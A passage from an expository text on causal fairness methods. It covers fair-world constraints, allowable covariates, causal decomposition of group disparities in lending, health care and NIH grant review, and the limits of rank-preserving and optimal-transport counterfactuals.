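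The simplest case has one mediator, M. Let Y(a, M(b)) be the outcome for someone who counts as a member of group A in every respect except that the mediator has the value it would have in group B. The total effect of group then splits into two parts:

direct effect = E[Y(a, M(b))] − E[Y(b)]

indirect effect = E[Y(a)] − E[Y(a, M(b))]

In the loan example, M is savings, and E[Y(a, M(b))] is 76%, the repayment rate group A would have if its savings were distributed like group B's. If nothing confounds these relationships, the indirect effect is the 6 points due to the difference in savings, and the direct effect is the remaining 8.5 points. A lender who considers savings a legitimate criterion would remove only the direct effect.

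There are many distributions without this direct effect. Nabi and Shpitser choose the one closest to the recorded distribution p and call it the "fair world", p*:

p* = the q that minimises D(p‖q), subject to ε₁ ≤ unfair effect under q ≤ ε₂

Here D(p‖q) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(p/q) over the recorded distribution. The modeller chooses the bounds ε₁ and ε₂ on the unfair effect, and setting both to zero removes it.

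Applying this to the loan example, with both bounds at zero, gives the following repayment rates.

| | Recorded | Fair world p* |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, high savings | 90% | 89.2% |
| Group A, low savings | 70% | 63.0% |
| Group B, high savings | 85% | 86.9% |
| Group B, low savings | 60% | 64.0% |
| Group A overall | 82% | 78.7% |
| Group B overall | 67.5% | 70.8% |

The adjustment changes both groups, so neither serves as the reference group, and it hardly alters their shares of high savers. A gap of 7.9 points remains because the lender has allowed group differences that come from savings. The direct effect is zero only on average. High savers in group A still repay 2.2 points more often than those in group B, and low savers in group A repay 1 point less often, but these differences cancel out when weighted by the shares of high and low savers in group B.

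Nabi and Shpitser estimate p* from a sample using constrained maximum likelihood. Ordinary maximum likelihood chooses the model parameters under which the observed data are most probable, which in a large sample is the same as minimising the divergence from p. They add the condition that the estimated unfair effect must stay within the bounds. In a linear regression without interactions, the direct effect is the coefficient of the protected attribute, so setting it to zero means dropping the attribute. In most other models, the condition is a complicated function of many parameters, and the optimisation is hard.

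An unfair effect may also be impossible to compute from the data. Suppose an unrecorded factor influences both how many children applicants have and whether the agency hires them. The direct effect of sex then can't be separated from the effect through children. This doesn't matter to the agency, which wants to remove both and can estimate their sum. If only the direct effect were unfair, the agency could limit it by limiting the sum, but only when both effects had the same sign. Nabi and Shpitser reject an earlier proposal to delete arrows from the graph until the effect can be computed, calling this "redefining success". They would rather make no correction for now than base one on a graph that nobody believes.

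### New applicants come from the real world

New applicants come from the real-world distribution p, not the fair distribution p*. Nobody knows what savings an applicant would have had in the fair world, so Nabi and Shpitser average over the possible values. The prediction then uses only the variables whose distribution is the same in p and p*, such as age.

This can discard a lot of information. In the loan example, the most direct way of estimating the effect leaves only the group to predict from. Everyone in group A gets a prediction of 78.7% and everyone in group B 70.8%, whatever their savings. A lender with a cut-off of 75% would approve all of group A and nobody in group B, even though the method is meant to remove the direct effect of group. Other ways of estimating the effect also average over group, so everyone gets the same prediction. Real data contain more features, so the loss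 is smaller. On the American census data, Nabi and Shpitser treated the direct effect of sex and its effect through marital status as unfair. Removing both lowered accuracy from 82% to 72%. Dropping the sex column left accuracy at 82%, but it doesn't remove the effect through marital status.

They regard some loss as unavoidable because using all the information "as effectively as possible" is what makes the predictions discriminatory. Their later work shows that much of the loss was avoidable. Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2019), in *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models*, rewrite the outcome model so that the unfair effect is a single coefficient, which standard software can set to zero. This works whenever the direct path is among the unfair ones. They also let the distribution of baseline features such as age change, whereas the original method gave every recorded person the same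 weight. With more parts free to change, p* is at least as close to p as before. They also train on past cases and new applicants together, treating the applicants' outcomes as missing data, so they no longer always have to average over an applicant's known features.

In a simulation with a direct effect of 2.19, every constrained method reduced the effect to 0.05 or less, but their prediction errors differed widely.

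| Method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| No constraint | 1.00 |
| Original method | 3.50 |
| Single coefficient | 3.38 |
| Baseline features may change | 1.17 |
| Both changes | 1.57 |

The single coefficient makes the problem easier to solve but barely improves the predictions on its own. Almost all the improvement comes from the methods that avoid averaging, but these methods require the lender to retrain the model whenever new applications arrive.

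Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2019), in *Learning Optimal Fair Policies*, extend the fair world from predictions to decisions and allow several constraints at once. Their example is a child-abuse hotline that decides which families to visit. Race must not affect this decision directly, but may perhaps affect it through circumstances that actually predict abuse. Race should also not affect whether the authorities separate a child from its family, either directly or through the hotline's decision. Nabi and colleagues don't defend these choices. They expect policymakers, legal experts, bioethicists or the public to decide which causal paths to allow.

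### Declaring variables admissible

Choosing paths requires a causal graph, and many organisations don't have one. Salimi and colleagues require the user only to list the admissible variables, those through which the protected attribute is allowed to influence the outcome. All others count as inadmissible.

Comparing admission rates is not enough to find discrimination, as their two invented colleges show.

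| Admission rate | Department 1 | Department 2 | Whole college |
|---|---|---|---|
| College I, men | 80% | 20% | 32% |
| College I, women | 20% | 80% | 32% |
| College II, men | 100% | 44% | 50% |
| College II, women | 80% | 20% | 50% |

College I selects applicants by their hobbies, which differ between men and women. It discriminates in both departments, but in opposite directions, so the overall admission rates for men and women are equal. College II admits everyone who is qualified and nobody else, and half of each sex is qualified. The admission rates within its departments differ only because sex and qualifications together influence where people apply. For example, only ten men apply to Department 1, and all of them are qualified.

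Salimi and colleagues call a decision "justifiably fair" if changing people's sex would not change the admission rate once an intervention has fixed the admissible variables, whether or not it fixes any others as well:

P(admission | do(man), do(K = k)) = P(admission | do(woman), do(K = k))

for every set of variables K that includes all the admissible ones. With department as the admissible variable, College I fails and College II passes. If every causal path from sex to admission goes through an admissible variable, the condition holds.

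Their program, Capuchin, repairs the training data without estimating these interventions. It inserts and deletes rows until the outcome is independent of the inadmissible variables among people with the same values of the admissible ones, and it tries to change as few rows as possible. Finding the smallest repair is computationally hard, so one version translates the task into a logic problem for an existing solver. On the census data, this version removed almost half of the measured discrimination and lowered accuracy by 1%. Salimi and colleagues prove that any classifier that uses all the admissible variables and accurately predicts the repaired outcomes is justifiably fair.

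Capuchin enforces a condition that is sufficient for fairness but not necessary. If College II declared only the department admissible, the repair would also make admission independent of qualifications within each department, even though the college was already fair. The user therefore has to list every variable that should keep its influence, including variables unrelated to sex.

### Which group sets the standard?

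Anyone who removes a difference also has to choose what replaces it. Bothmann and colleagues usually warp women's data to match men's, but they consider it "equally valid" to warp men's data to match women's, or both to something in between. In the loan example, removing every effect of group could lead to any of these worlds:

| Reference | High savers in each group | Repayment with high and low savings | Overall repayment |
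|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60% | 90%, 70% | 82% |
| Group B | 30% | 85%, 60% | 67.5% |
| Both groups pooled | 45% | 88.3%, 63.6% | 74.75% |

A lender with a cut-off of 75% approves the high savers in every case, but their share of each group depends on the reference. With group A as the reference, the share is 60% and nobody loses a loan, but the lender expects 82% of all borrowers to repay, although the recorded rate is 74.75%. With group B as the reference, the share is 30%, so half of the high savers in group A lose their loans, and nobody in group B gains one. The pooled version gives a share of 45% and keeps the overall repayment rate. Its model is the same as one fitted to the recorded data without the group column, so only the changes to applicants' savings make the groups' predictions equal.

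Bothmann and colleagues tested men and women as the reference group, but not a midpoint between them, in simulated credit data in which 31% of the borrowers were women. The average gap in predictions fell from 11.2 points to about 0.2 with men as the reference and 0.7 with women. Individuals ranked in nearly the same order in both versions, with a rank correlation of 0.96, but the general level of the predictions differed. A lender that gives a fixed number of loans to the applicants with the highest predictions would therefore make similar decisions either way. They recommend using the larger group as the reference because it gives better estimates of the distribution to copy. This reason is statistical and has no bearing on which level is fair.

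One can also let accuracy determine the level. Nabi and Benkeser (2024), in *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints*, leave the data alone and look for the smallest change to a model's predictions that removes the unfair effect. If ψ(z) is the original prediction for someone with characteristics z, and the model minimises squared error, the corrected prediction is

ψ*(z) = ψ(z) − Θ × D(z) / σ²

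Θ is the unfair effect, D(z) measures how much that effect would change if the predictions for people with characteristics z changed, and σ² is the average of D(z)² over the population. The correction is largest where it removes the most unfairness for the least loss of accuracy, and it averages to zero.

If only the direct effect counts as unfair in the loan example, the correction lowers predictions by 6.3 points for low savers in group A and by 1.8 points for high savers in group A, and raises them by 3.6 points for everyone in group B. Predictions for low savers in group A change most because these borrowers are only 20% of the total but have a weight of 70% in the calculation of the direct effect. In both groups, predictions end up at about 88% for high savers and about 64% for low savers, and the overall average stays at 74.75%. Giving everyone the predictions for group A would also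 remove the direct effect, but it would raise the average to 79%. The corrected model still uses each applicant's savings, but it also requires their group as an input.

### What people consider fair

If the choice is moral, it seems natural to ask people what they think. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026), Tong, Jung and colleagues asked 85 people about a hypothetical system that detects cancer in patients of two races. Participants learned how accurate a separate model for each race would be, for example 88% and 78%, and how much training data there was for each race. They then rated the fairness of three joint models from 1 to 7: one with 88% accuracy for both races, one with 83% for both, and one that kept the original 88% and 78%.

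Participants preferred joint models that were equally accurate for both races when the separate models were equally accurate, or when they had no information about the separate models. When the separate models' accuracies differed by 10 points, the joint model that kept the difference received the highest average rating. Its rating was clearly higher than that of a model with the average of the two accuracies for both races, but its lead over a model with the higher accuracy, 88%, for both races was less certain. This preference is surprising, because the 88% model would be better for one race and no worse for the other. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants used the original accuracies as a baseline.

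Participants' ratings also depended on the apparent cause of the difference. When the race with more training data had the more accurate model, a shortage of data could explain the gap, and the ratings of the three joint models did not differ significantly. When the race with less data had the more accurate model, participants more clearly favoured keeping the gap, apparently because they concluded that cancer was harder to detect in the other race.

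These results give only limited guidance on which effects to remove, because the participants were mostly young people with some technical training, and they judged differences in a model's accuracy rather than in savings, qualifications or approval rates. A patient gains nothing from a less accurate diagnosis, but a loan or university place given to one applicant may not be available to another.

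## What can be measured once the groups have the same composition?

Someone can judge a difference between groups to be unjust without knowing what would change if it disappeared. In the loan example, group A's repayment rate is 14.5 percentage points higher than group B's. Health researchers use causal decomposition to estimate how much of such a gap would remain if a modifiable factor, such as savings or medical treatment, had the same distribution in both groups.

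### Changing savings instead of group membership

Researchers often include race in regressions along with income, education and other variables, and then have to explain what its coefficient means. *On the causal interpretation of race in regressions* (VanderWeele and Robinson, 2013) suggests reading the coefficient as the part of a racial gap that would remain if the groups had the same distribution of, for example, socioeconomic status early in life. The hypothetical intervention changes socioeconomic status, while race only determines which people the researcher compares.

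Benmarhnia, Hajat and Kaufman (2021), in *Inferential challenges when assessing racial/ethnic health disparities in environmental research*, apply this reading to air pollution. The coefficient for race is the health gap that would remain if black residents breathed as much fine particulate matter as white residents. VanderWeele and Robinson also discuss a stronger reading, in which the effect of race is the joint effect of skin colour, parents' skin colour, genetic background and cultural context. That reading requires interventions on these factors, which are much harder to imagine than an intervention on air pollution.

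For the loans, let S* be a level of savings drawn at random from group A's distribution, and let Y(S*) be the outcome that a borrower would have with those savings. The gap splits into two parts:

gap removed = E[Y(S*) | B] − E[Y | B]

gap remaining = E[Y | A] − E[Y(S*) | B]

Both formulas leave everyone in their own group. Because savings are drawn at random, the lender doesn't need to work out what a particular borrower would have saved as a member of group A, so it needs no assumption about ranks. It also doesn't matter why the groups differ. If past housing policy affected both where group B lives and how often its members repay, the policy contributes to the gap but biases the estimate only if it also makes savings and repayment correlate within group B.

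### When do the 7.5 points become a causal claim?

When group B's records are reweighted to match group A's composition, the group's repayment rate is 75%, which is 7.5 points above its recorded rate. As a description, this figure is only a weighted average of the records.

The causal claim is that 75% of group B would repay if someone changed its members' savings so that 60% had high savings. This holds only if savings and repayment have no common cause within group B. They can have a common cause within group A without affecting the claim, because group A's savings are not changed.

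Suppose a steady job makes people in group B more likely both to save and to repay. The following figures are consistent with the original example.

| Borrowers in group B | Number per 1,000 | Repayment | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady job, high savings | 240 | 90% | 0.95 |
| Steady job, low savings | 140 | 80% | 1.09 |
| No steady job, high savings | 60 | 65% | 6.20 |
| No steady job, low savings | 560 | 55% | 0.44 |

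High savers still repay at 85% and low savers at 60%. But among people with the same kind of job, high savings raise repayment by only 10 points. The other 15 points of the difference arise because 80% of high savers have steady jobs, compared with 20% of low savers. If another 30% of group B had high savings, repayment would rise by 3 points, to 70.5%, and a gap of 11.5 points would remain. A lender that has only the savings column can't tell this case from one in which higher savings would cause the full 7.5-point rise.

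If the lender has recorded jobs, it can correct the estimate with the weights in the last column:

w = P(savings | A) / P(savings | B, job)

These weights give 60% of group B high savings, both among people with steady jobs and among those without, and the weighted repayment rate is 70.5%. Adding jobs to an ordinary regression would not achieve the same adjustment. Benmarhnia and colleagues point out that regression adjustment is biased if another mediator affects the factor under study. Here, group may affect jobs, and jobs affect savings. Leaving jobs out of the regression confounds the effect of savings, but including them also removes the part of the gap that arises through jobs, which an intervention on savings would leave in place.

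Three further conditions apply. Both levels of savings must occur among people in group B with each kind of job. One borrower's savings must not affect whether another repays. Savings that come from the intervention must also affect repayment in the same way as the savings on record. This is doubtful if the intervention is a grant, because people who saved the money themselves may have done so through habits that also help them repay.

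### Which differences are allowable?

The effect of equalising savings also depends on whether the programme ignores jobs or gives borrowers in group B the savings of people in group A with the same kind of job. Suppose that 80% of group A have steady jobs, and that 70% of those with steady jobs have high savings, compared with 20% of the others. Matching within each kind of job would raise the share of high savers in group B only from 30% to 39%, so repayment would rise by 0.9 percentage points instead of 3. The two figures are the causal effects of different interventions.

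Jackson (2019), in *Meaningful causal decompositions in health equity research*, asks researchers to make this choice explicit. Covariates are "allowable" if it is fair for groups to differ because of them. Researchers adjust for outcome-allowable covariates when they measure the gap in outcomes, and may use target-allowable covariates to guide the intervention. They can still use non-allowable covariates to control for confounding.

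In Jackson's example, black and white patients arrive at a clinic with uncontrolled high blood pressure. Clinicians decide whether to intensify treatment, and six months later the researcher measures blood pressure again. The researcher wants to know how much smaller the racial gap in uncontrolled blood pressure would be if black patients had the same chance of more intensive treatment as similar white patients.

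Jackson would adjust the gap in outcomes for age and sex. Black patients are typically younger than white patients, and older patients have more trouble controlling their blood pressure, so ignoring age would hide part of the unfair difference. Jackson would not adjust for diabetes, even though it is more common among the black patients. A clinician can't undo a patient's history but can respond to it, for instance by consulting a specialist, and a worse outcome may mean that no clinician responded.

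The decision to intensify treatment, however, should depend on age, sex, current blood pressure and diabetes, because medical ethics requires decisions to be clinically appropriate. It should not depend on education or private insurance. If the intervention matched patients on education, it would preserve any racial difference in treatment that arises because doctors treat less educated patients differently.

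These choices can change with the purpose of the study. If a regulator ranked clinics by unadjusted outcomes, clinics whose patients have many illnesses would score worse and might start to avoid such patients. A study of that ranking might therefore treat existing illnesses as outcome-allowable.

Older methods make the same choices without stating them. Jackson works out what each would imply for the blood pressure example.

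| Method | Adjusts the outcome gap for | Lets treatment also depend on | Uses only against confounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oaxaca-Blinder regression | nothing | nothing | all covariates |
| Oaxaca-Blinder by reweighting | nothing | all covariates | nothing |
| Natural direct and indirect effects | all covariates | nothing further | nothing |
| Path-specific effects, one version | age, sex | nothing further | education, insurance, diabetes, blood pressure |
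| Path-specific effects, another version | age, sex | education, insurance, diabetes, blood pressure | nothing |
| Jackson's choice | age, sex | diabetes, blood pressure | education, insurance |

The first row implies treating people without regard to their blood pressure, and the third excludes from the gap any difference that results from poorer education or insurance. A researcher who chooses a method for its convenient software is also adopting one of these positions.

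### The Institute of Medicine's definition

A widely used default for health care, as opposed to health, comes from the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body. It counts a difference in quality of care between racial or ethnic groups as a disparity unless the patients' health, medical needs or own wishes about treatment explain it. Researchers usually apply this definition by adjusting for health but not for socioeconomic status. So if black patients receive a procedure less often, the difference counts as a disparity when it arises because they are poorer, but not when it arises because fewer of them need the procedure.

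This is awkward to do with weights, because health and income are related. Weighting white patients to be as ill as black patients also changes how rich they are. Choi (2024), in *Propensity score analysis for health care disparities*, solves the problem by weighting on everything and then "deweighting" on socioeconomic status. Let e(x) be the probability that a patient with characteristics x belongs to the minority, and let e(s) be the same probability given only education and income. The weights are

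minority: e(s) / e(x)

majority: [1 − e(s)] / [1 − e(x)]

Suppose 25% of low-income patients are black, but only 15% of low-income patients with very low blood pressure are black. Each black patient with a low income and very low blood pressure then gets a weight of 0.25 / 0.15, or about 1.67. After weighting, very low blood pressure is as common among low-income black patients as among all low-income patients, while the share of black patients who have low incomes stays the same.

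Choi applied the weights to 5,380 critically ill patients, 920 of them black, to see whether black patients were less likely to receive a right heart catheter, a device for monitoring the heart. Doctors at the time believed the catheter helped, although the original study of these patients linked it to worse survival. The table gives the difference in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. Negative numbers mean black patients received the catheter less often. The unadjusted difference was −1.86 (−5.25 to 1.59).

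| Adjusted for | Health of all patients as standard | Health of black patients as standard |
|---|---|---|
| Health and socioeconomic status | −0.16 (−4.70 to 4.38) | 1.51 (−2.28 to 5.30) |
| Health only, ordinary weights | −0.03 (−3.75 to 3.69) | −0.14 (−3.76 to 3.47) |
| Health only, deweighting | −2.44 (−6.65 to 1.77) | −0.35 (−4.12 to 3.41) |

Every interval includes zero, so these data do not establish a disparity in either direction. The estimate does depend on the definition and, again, on the reference population.

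Deweighting also only partly fits the Institute of Medicine's definition of a disparity, which excludes differences in care due to clinical need. It equalises health between the groups among patients with the same education and income, but not between the groups as a whole. If poorer patients are sicker and black patients are more often poor, black patients remain sicker on average after weighting. Under deweighting, any resulting difference in care still counts as a disparity.

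Choi's weights describe a gap but do not predict the result of any intervention. Causal decomposition can divide the covariates in the same way, using clinical need to guide treatment and leaving income out of the decision, but it requires an assumption about confounding.

### Estimating the effect of a fair intervention

Jackson and colleagues' 2026 work on estimation starts by describing the experiment an analyst would ideally run. Researchers enrol members of both groups so that the outcome-allowable covariates, such as age and sex, have the same distribution in each. They then randomly divide each group into two arms. Nobody intervenes in the first arm, while in the second, members of the disadvantaged group receive treatment at random, with the same probabilities as members of the advantaged group who share their allowable covariates. Comparing the gap between the groups in each arm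 shows how much the intervention would change it.

To replace this experiment with existing records, the analyst must assume that

- the groups overlap on the outcome-allowable covariates,
- they also overlap on the covariates that guide treatment,
- enrolling people in the study would not change their outcomes,
- the recorded covariates account for all confounding between treatment and outcome in the disadvantaged group,
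- every treatment that the intervention might assign also occurs among comparable people in that group,
- and an assigned treatment has the same effect as one that people received anyway.

The simplest estimator extends the Oaxaca-Blinder method. It multiplies the factor's effect by the difference in the factor's average between the groups, after weighting the groups to have the same distribution of allowable covariates. In the example with steady jobs and no allowable covariates, this is 10 × 0.3 = 3 points. This answer is right because high savings help everyone in group B equally. If savings helped people without steady jobs more, the estimator could be wrong.

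More flexible estimators need probabilities like those in the weights above. These are easy to estimate when savings are recorded only as high or low. If savings are recorded in dollars, the analyst has to model their distribution for every combination of covariates, and an error in that model can distort the result. Jackson and colleagues propose "bridging" estimators that avoid modelling this distribution. They use the fact that, in the second arm of the ideal experiment, treatment is unrelated to the non-allowable covariates among people with the same allowable ones. This lets the analyst construct artificial samples, and then either average over observed values or replace the ratio of two distributions with odds. Odds are easier to model because any classifier that predicts which of two samples a person comes from can estimate them.

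They also propose estimators that can still give the right answer when some of their models are wrong. These fit a series of regressions for the outcome and weight each one to resemble the second arm. Each step works if either its regression or its weights are correct, so with two steps, four combinations give the right answer. One version also needs a correct model of the treatment. None of these estimators corrects for unrecorded confounders.

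### Prevalence, effect and selection

A factor can contribute to a gap even if it is equally common in both groups, because it may help one group more. Yu and Elwert separate these contributions. Let D be 1 for people with high savings and 0 for everyone else, let Y⁰ be a person's outcome with low savings, and let τ be the effect that high savings would have on that person. The subscripts a and b mark averages within each group. The gap between the groups is then the sum of four components:

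| Component | Formula | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | E_a(Y⁰) − E_b(Y⁰) | 70 − 60 = 10 |
| Prevalence | E_b(τ) × [E_a(D) − E_b(D)] | 25 × 0.3 = 7.5 |
| Effect | E_a(D) × [E_a(τ) − E_b(τ)] | 0.6 × (20 − 25) = −3 |
| Selection | Cov_a(D, τ) − Cov_b(D, τ) | 0 |

The baseline component is the gap that would exist if everyone had low savings. The prevalence component is the part of the gap due to group A's larger share of high savers. The effect component is negative because high savings help group B more, which narrows the gap. The three components add up to 14.5 points, and the baseline and effect components together make up the 7 points that would remain after equalising savings. The last column requires the assumption that nothing confounds savings and repayment in either group, whereas estimating the 7.5 points alone required this assumption only for group B.

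The new component, selection, is positive if people with high savings are more likely to benefit from them in group A than in group B. Suppose a course on managing money raises the chance of repayment by 20 points for half of each group and does nothing for the other half. Half of each group attends. If everyone who attends from group A benefits, the course raises that group's repayment rate by 10 points. If people in group B attend at random, their group's rate rises by only 5 points. The course then widens the gap by 5 points, even though attendance and the average effect are the same in both groups.

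Causal decomposition with random draws doesn't separate selection from prevalence. Suppose the groups are reversed, so the people who benefit attend in group B and attendance is random in group A. Giving group B random draws from group A's attendance would leave the number of participants unchanged but give half the places to people who gain nothing. Group B's repayment rate would fall by 5 points. Yu and Elwert therefore divide the intervention into three steps. They first randomise the factor within each group, then equalise how common it is, and finally remove it from everyone. The changes in the gap are the selection, prevalence and effect components, in that order, and the remaining gap is the baseline.

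They used this to study how far college explains why the children of richer parents earn more. The data cover 2,008 Americans who were 14 to 17 in 1979. Those from the top 40% of families by income ranked 21 percentiles higher in adult income than those from the bottom 40%. By age 29, 34% of the richer group had graduated from college, compared with 9% of the poorer group.

Nearly 90% of the gap was a baseline difference that would exist even if nobody graduated from college. The difference in graduation rates accounted for about 15%. Selection reduced the gap by about 7%, because graduates from poorer families tended to be people who gained more from a degree, while graduates from richer families tended to be people who gained less. The selection estimate was statistically significant with all three machine learning methods but not with conventional regression models. The average effect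 of college did not differ significantly between the groups.

Yu and Elwert also equalised graduation only among people with similar scores on a test of academic achievement, which amounts to treating achievement as an allowable covariate. The contribution of graduation rates then fell from about 15% of the gap to between 3% and 6%. An unmeasured confounder could reduce the estimated contribution of graduation rates to zero only if it were about three times as strong as young people's own expectations about their education.

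### Which research proposals get discussed?

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) discusses only about half of the proposals it receives for its main type of research grant. Earlier work found that this selection step contributed more than any other to the funding gap between Black and white scientists. In *Causal decomposition of Black-white disparities in NIH's selection of proposals*, Prakash, Lee and Erosheva (2026) used causal decomposition to look for factors that could close the gap at this step.

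The data come from 2014 to 2016 and contain all the available proposals by Black lead scientists and a sample of those by white ones. Panels discussed 56.4% of the white scientists' proposals and 43.9% of the Black scientists'. Prakash and colleagues estimate the gap at 12.3 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval of 11.3 to 16.3. A separate calculation gives a wider interval of 8 to 16 points.

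Before a panel meets, reviewers give each proposal a preliminary overall score from 1 (best) to 9. The proposals with the worst scores normally drop out, but any panel member without a conflict of interest can rescue one. The causal graph places three sets of variables between race and selection:

- the scientist's degree, career stage and institution, and whether the proposal is a renewal or a resubmission,
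- the NIH organisation and review group that handle the proposal,
- and the preliminary overall score.

The graph treats gender and ethnicity as associated with race, without saying which causes which.

Prakash and colleagues then equalised one set of factors at a time. To equalise scores, they gave each Black scientist's proposal a score drawn at random from those of white scientists with the same gender and ethnicity whose proposals went to the same review group and NIH organisation. In Jackson's terms, gender, ethnicity, review group and NIH organisation are allowable covariates, while career stage, institution and similar characteristics only control for confounding. Each review group discusses a limited number of proposals, so a better score for one can push out another. Prakash and colleagues therefore kept the share of proposals discussed in each group at its recorded level.

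Equalising the scores reduced the gap to 0.1 points, with a credible interval of −2.7 to 2.9. Equalising career stage, degree and institution hardly changed the gap, and neither did equalising the type of proposal or the part of the NIH that handled it.

The result holds only if no unrecorded factor affects both the scores and the decision to discuss a proposal. Prakash and colleagues say the main threat is aspects of a proposal's quality that the scores miss. They had no data on publication records or professional networks, and no proposals from scientists who had not given full demographic information.

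The NIH uses these scores to decide which proposals to discuss, so the finding is less surprising than it may sound, even if the assumptions hold. It does suggest that panels add little to the gap when they rescue proposals. Prakash and colleagues do not claim to estimate an effect of race and do not explain why the scores differ. They recommend looking for interventions earlier in the process that would narrow the difference in scores.

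One such change took effect in January 2025, when reviewers stopped scoring the scientist and the research environment from 1 to 9. They now judge only whether each is appropriate or has gaps, which the NIH hopes will reduce the influence of reputation. Prakash and colleagues simulated this by converting the old scores into two values at various cut-offs. In a model where reviewers judge all criteria in parallel, as NIH documents describe, the gap hardly changed. In another model, where the overall score comes before the judgement of the research methods, a cut-off of 2 produced the largest gap, because most white scientists but far fewer Black scientists had scores of 1 or 2. At the most plausible cut-offs, neither model predicted a substantial improvement. The simulation assumes that reviewers would apply the new categories in line with their old scores, and no data from the new system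 were available to check this.

Experiments on the scores themselves have produced conflicting results. In one, removing the scientists' names from proposals halved the difference in average scores between Black and white scientists. In another, researchers put different names on otherwise identical proposals to change the apparent race of the scientist, and the scores differed little or not at all.

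## Does an equalised distribution identify a causal effect?

Experiments that change the name on a proposal measure how reviewers respond to the name, not what a Black scientist's proposal would have looked like after a career as a white scientist. People often make the second kind of claim about equalised distributions. A lender that repairs group B's savings to match group A's could be making any of three claims.

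The weakest claim is that the groups now match. This requires only good estimates of the two distributions, and anyone can check it on new borrowers.

A stronger claim is that some intervention would produce the new distribution. To predict how repayment would respond to an intervention on savings, the lender must assume that nothing confounds savings and repayment within group B, as in the example with steady jobs. If the intervention changes group membership, the lender must assume ignorability, which means that group B's members would on average look like group A's if they had belonged to group A.

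The strongest claim is that each borrower's new savings are what that borrower would have had. This requires ignorability and the correct pairing of people in group B with values in group A.

The claims roughly match the three rungs of Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation": observation, intervention and counterfactual. Makhlouf and colleagues use this ladder to rank nineteen causal fairness notions by how hard they are to apply.

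### Why data cannot reveal ranks

Suppose groups A and B have two members each. The incomes are $30,000 and $50,000 in group A, and $20,000 and $30,000 in group B. There are two ways to pair the members of B with the members of A.

| Recorded income in group B | New income if ranks stay the same | New income if ranks reverse |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 50 |
| 30 | 50 | 30 |

Both pairings give group B the incomes 30 and 50 and raise its average by 15, but the poorer person gains 10 under the first pairing and 30 under the second. More data would not show which pairing is correct, because nobody ever appears in both groups. Optimal transport selects the first pairing because its squared changes add up to 500 instead of 900, but the true effects need not minimise squared changes. The poorer person might work in a trade that excludes group B from its best jobs, while the other has a government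 job with a fixed salary. Belonging to group A would then raise the poorer person's income to 50 and leave the other's at 30, as in the second pairing.

*Causal Structure Learning* (2017), citing the statistician Philip Dawid, calls statements about how a person's noise terms would relate across different interventions "in principle unfalsifiable and untestable". The causal graph doesn't determine this relationship either, since the two earlier models of savings had the same graph but gave different answers. According to *Counterfactual explainability and analysis of variance* (2024), an analyst can estimate how a variable is distributed under each of two interventions, but no data can show which values from the two distributions belong together.

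If savings are only high or low, the possible answers fall within a range. *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* (2022) describes all the models that fit the same data on two yes-or-no variables. In the loan example, 300 of every 1,000 people in group B have high savings, and under ignorability 600 would have high savings as members of group A. If those 600 include all 300 current high savers, they also include 300 of the 700 low savers, or 43%. If they include none of the current high savers, they include 600 of the 700 low savers, or 86%. Rank preservation gives 43%, and the earlier model with two independent random numbers gives 60%.

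Modellers often choose a pairing without noticing. Someone who writes savings as a group average plus a personal noise term, and keeps that term fixed when the group changes, assumes that people keep their ranks. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) shows that an analyst can replace this assumption with another without changing the causal graph, the distribution of the data or the predicted effect of any intervention.

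*Learning Counterfactual Outcomes Under Rank Preservation* (2025) explicitly assumes that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, each person's outcome would have the same rank with and without a treatment. If those characteristics also account for all confounding, this is enough to compute an individual's counterfactual outcome. The analyst doesn't need a full structural causal model, but still has to rely on an assumption that no data can confirm.

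For categorical variables, *TACC* (2026) compares two ways of pairing that agree on all observable and interventional quantities. It recommends choosing between them based on whether the categories have a natural order, which a modeller usually knows. But the fact that "low" comes below "high" doesn't show that people would keep their places in that order. The paper validated its approach on synthetic data, where the true mechanism was known.

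### When optimal transport finds the right counterpart

De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues (2021), in *Transport-based Counterfactual Models*, work out when optimal transport gives the same answer as a structural causal model. They prove that it does if

- no recorded feature affects group membership, and no hidden factor affects both group membership and the features,
- a person's group and features determine their noise terms, so that each person has exactly one counterfactual,
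- the features have continuous distributions with finite variances,
- and the true map from one group to the other is the gradient of a convex function.

The first condition is enough for claims about groups, because it implies that group B would have had group A's recorded distribution if its members had belonged to group A. The lender then needs the causal model only to work out which value each person in group B would have had.

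With a single feature, the last condition means the map never reverses the order of two people, so the theorem assumes rank preservation instead of proving it. With several features, the condition is harder to interpret, but linear models satisfy it. Suppose being in group A adds 10 to a person's savings and 5 to their income, and each extra unit of savings adds another 0.5 to income. Each person in group B then has a counterpart whose savings and income are both 10 higher. Optimal transport finds this shift, but so does subtracting group B's averages from group A's.

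A lender can partly check such a model, because a constant shift leaves the spread of each feature unchanged. If savings have a standard deviation of 5 in group B and 10 in group A, as in the earlier example, the model is wrong. Transport still finds the right counterparts in another model from De Lara and colleagues, in which every feature is more spread out in one group by the same factor.

Optimal transport fails in another of their examples. Group membership has no effect on a first feature, x₁, but adds x₁² to a second. Someone with x₁ = 3, for example, should gain 9 on the second feature and keep the same x₁. The causal map isn't the gradient of any function, so optimal transport can't produce it. Transport instead changes some people's x₁, because that shortens the total distance. The sequential method of Fernandes Machado and colleagues would leave x₁ unchanged, provided the lender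 had drawn the right graph.

Because many pairings are possible, a lender can also choose one that hides discrimination. Suppose it approves the person in group B who earns 20 and refuses the one who earns 30, while in group A it refuses the person who earns 30 and approves the one who earns 50. If the pairing preserves income ranks, both members of group B would have received the opposite decision in group A. If it reverses them, the person who earns 20 is paired with the one who earns 50, and the two who earn 30 are paired with each other. Nobody's decision would then change, so the lender can call its rule counterfactually fair. De Lara and colleagues prove that every classifier with demographic parity has some pairing that makes it look counterfactually fair. They conclude that practitioners must be able to justify the pairing they use.

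### A randomised trial that nobody ran

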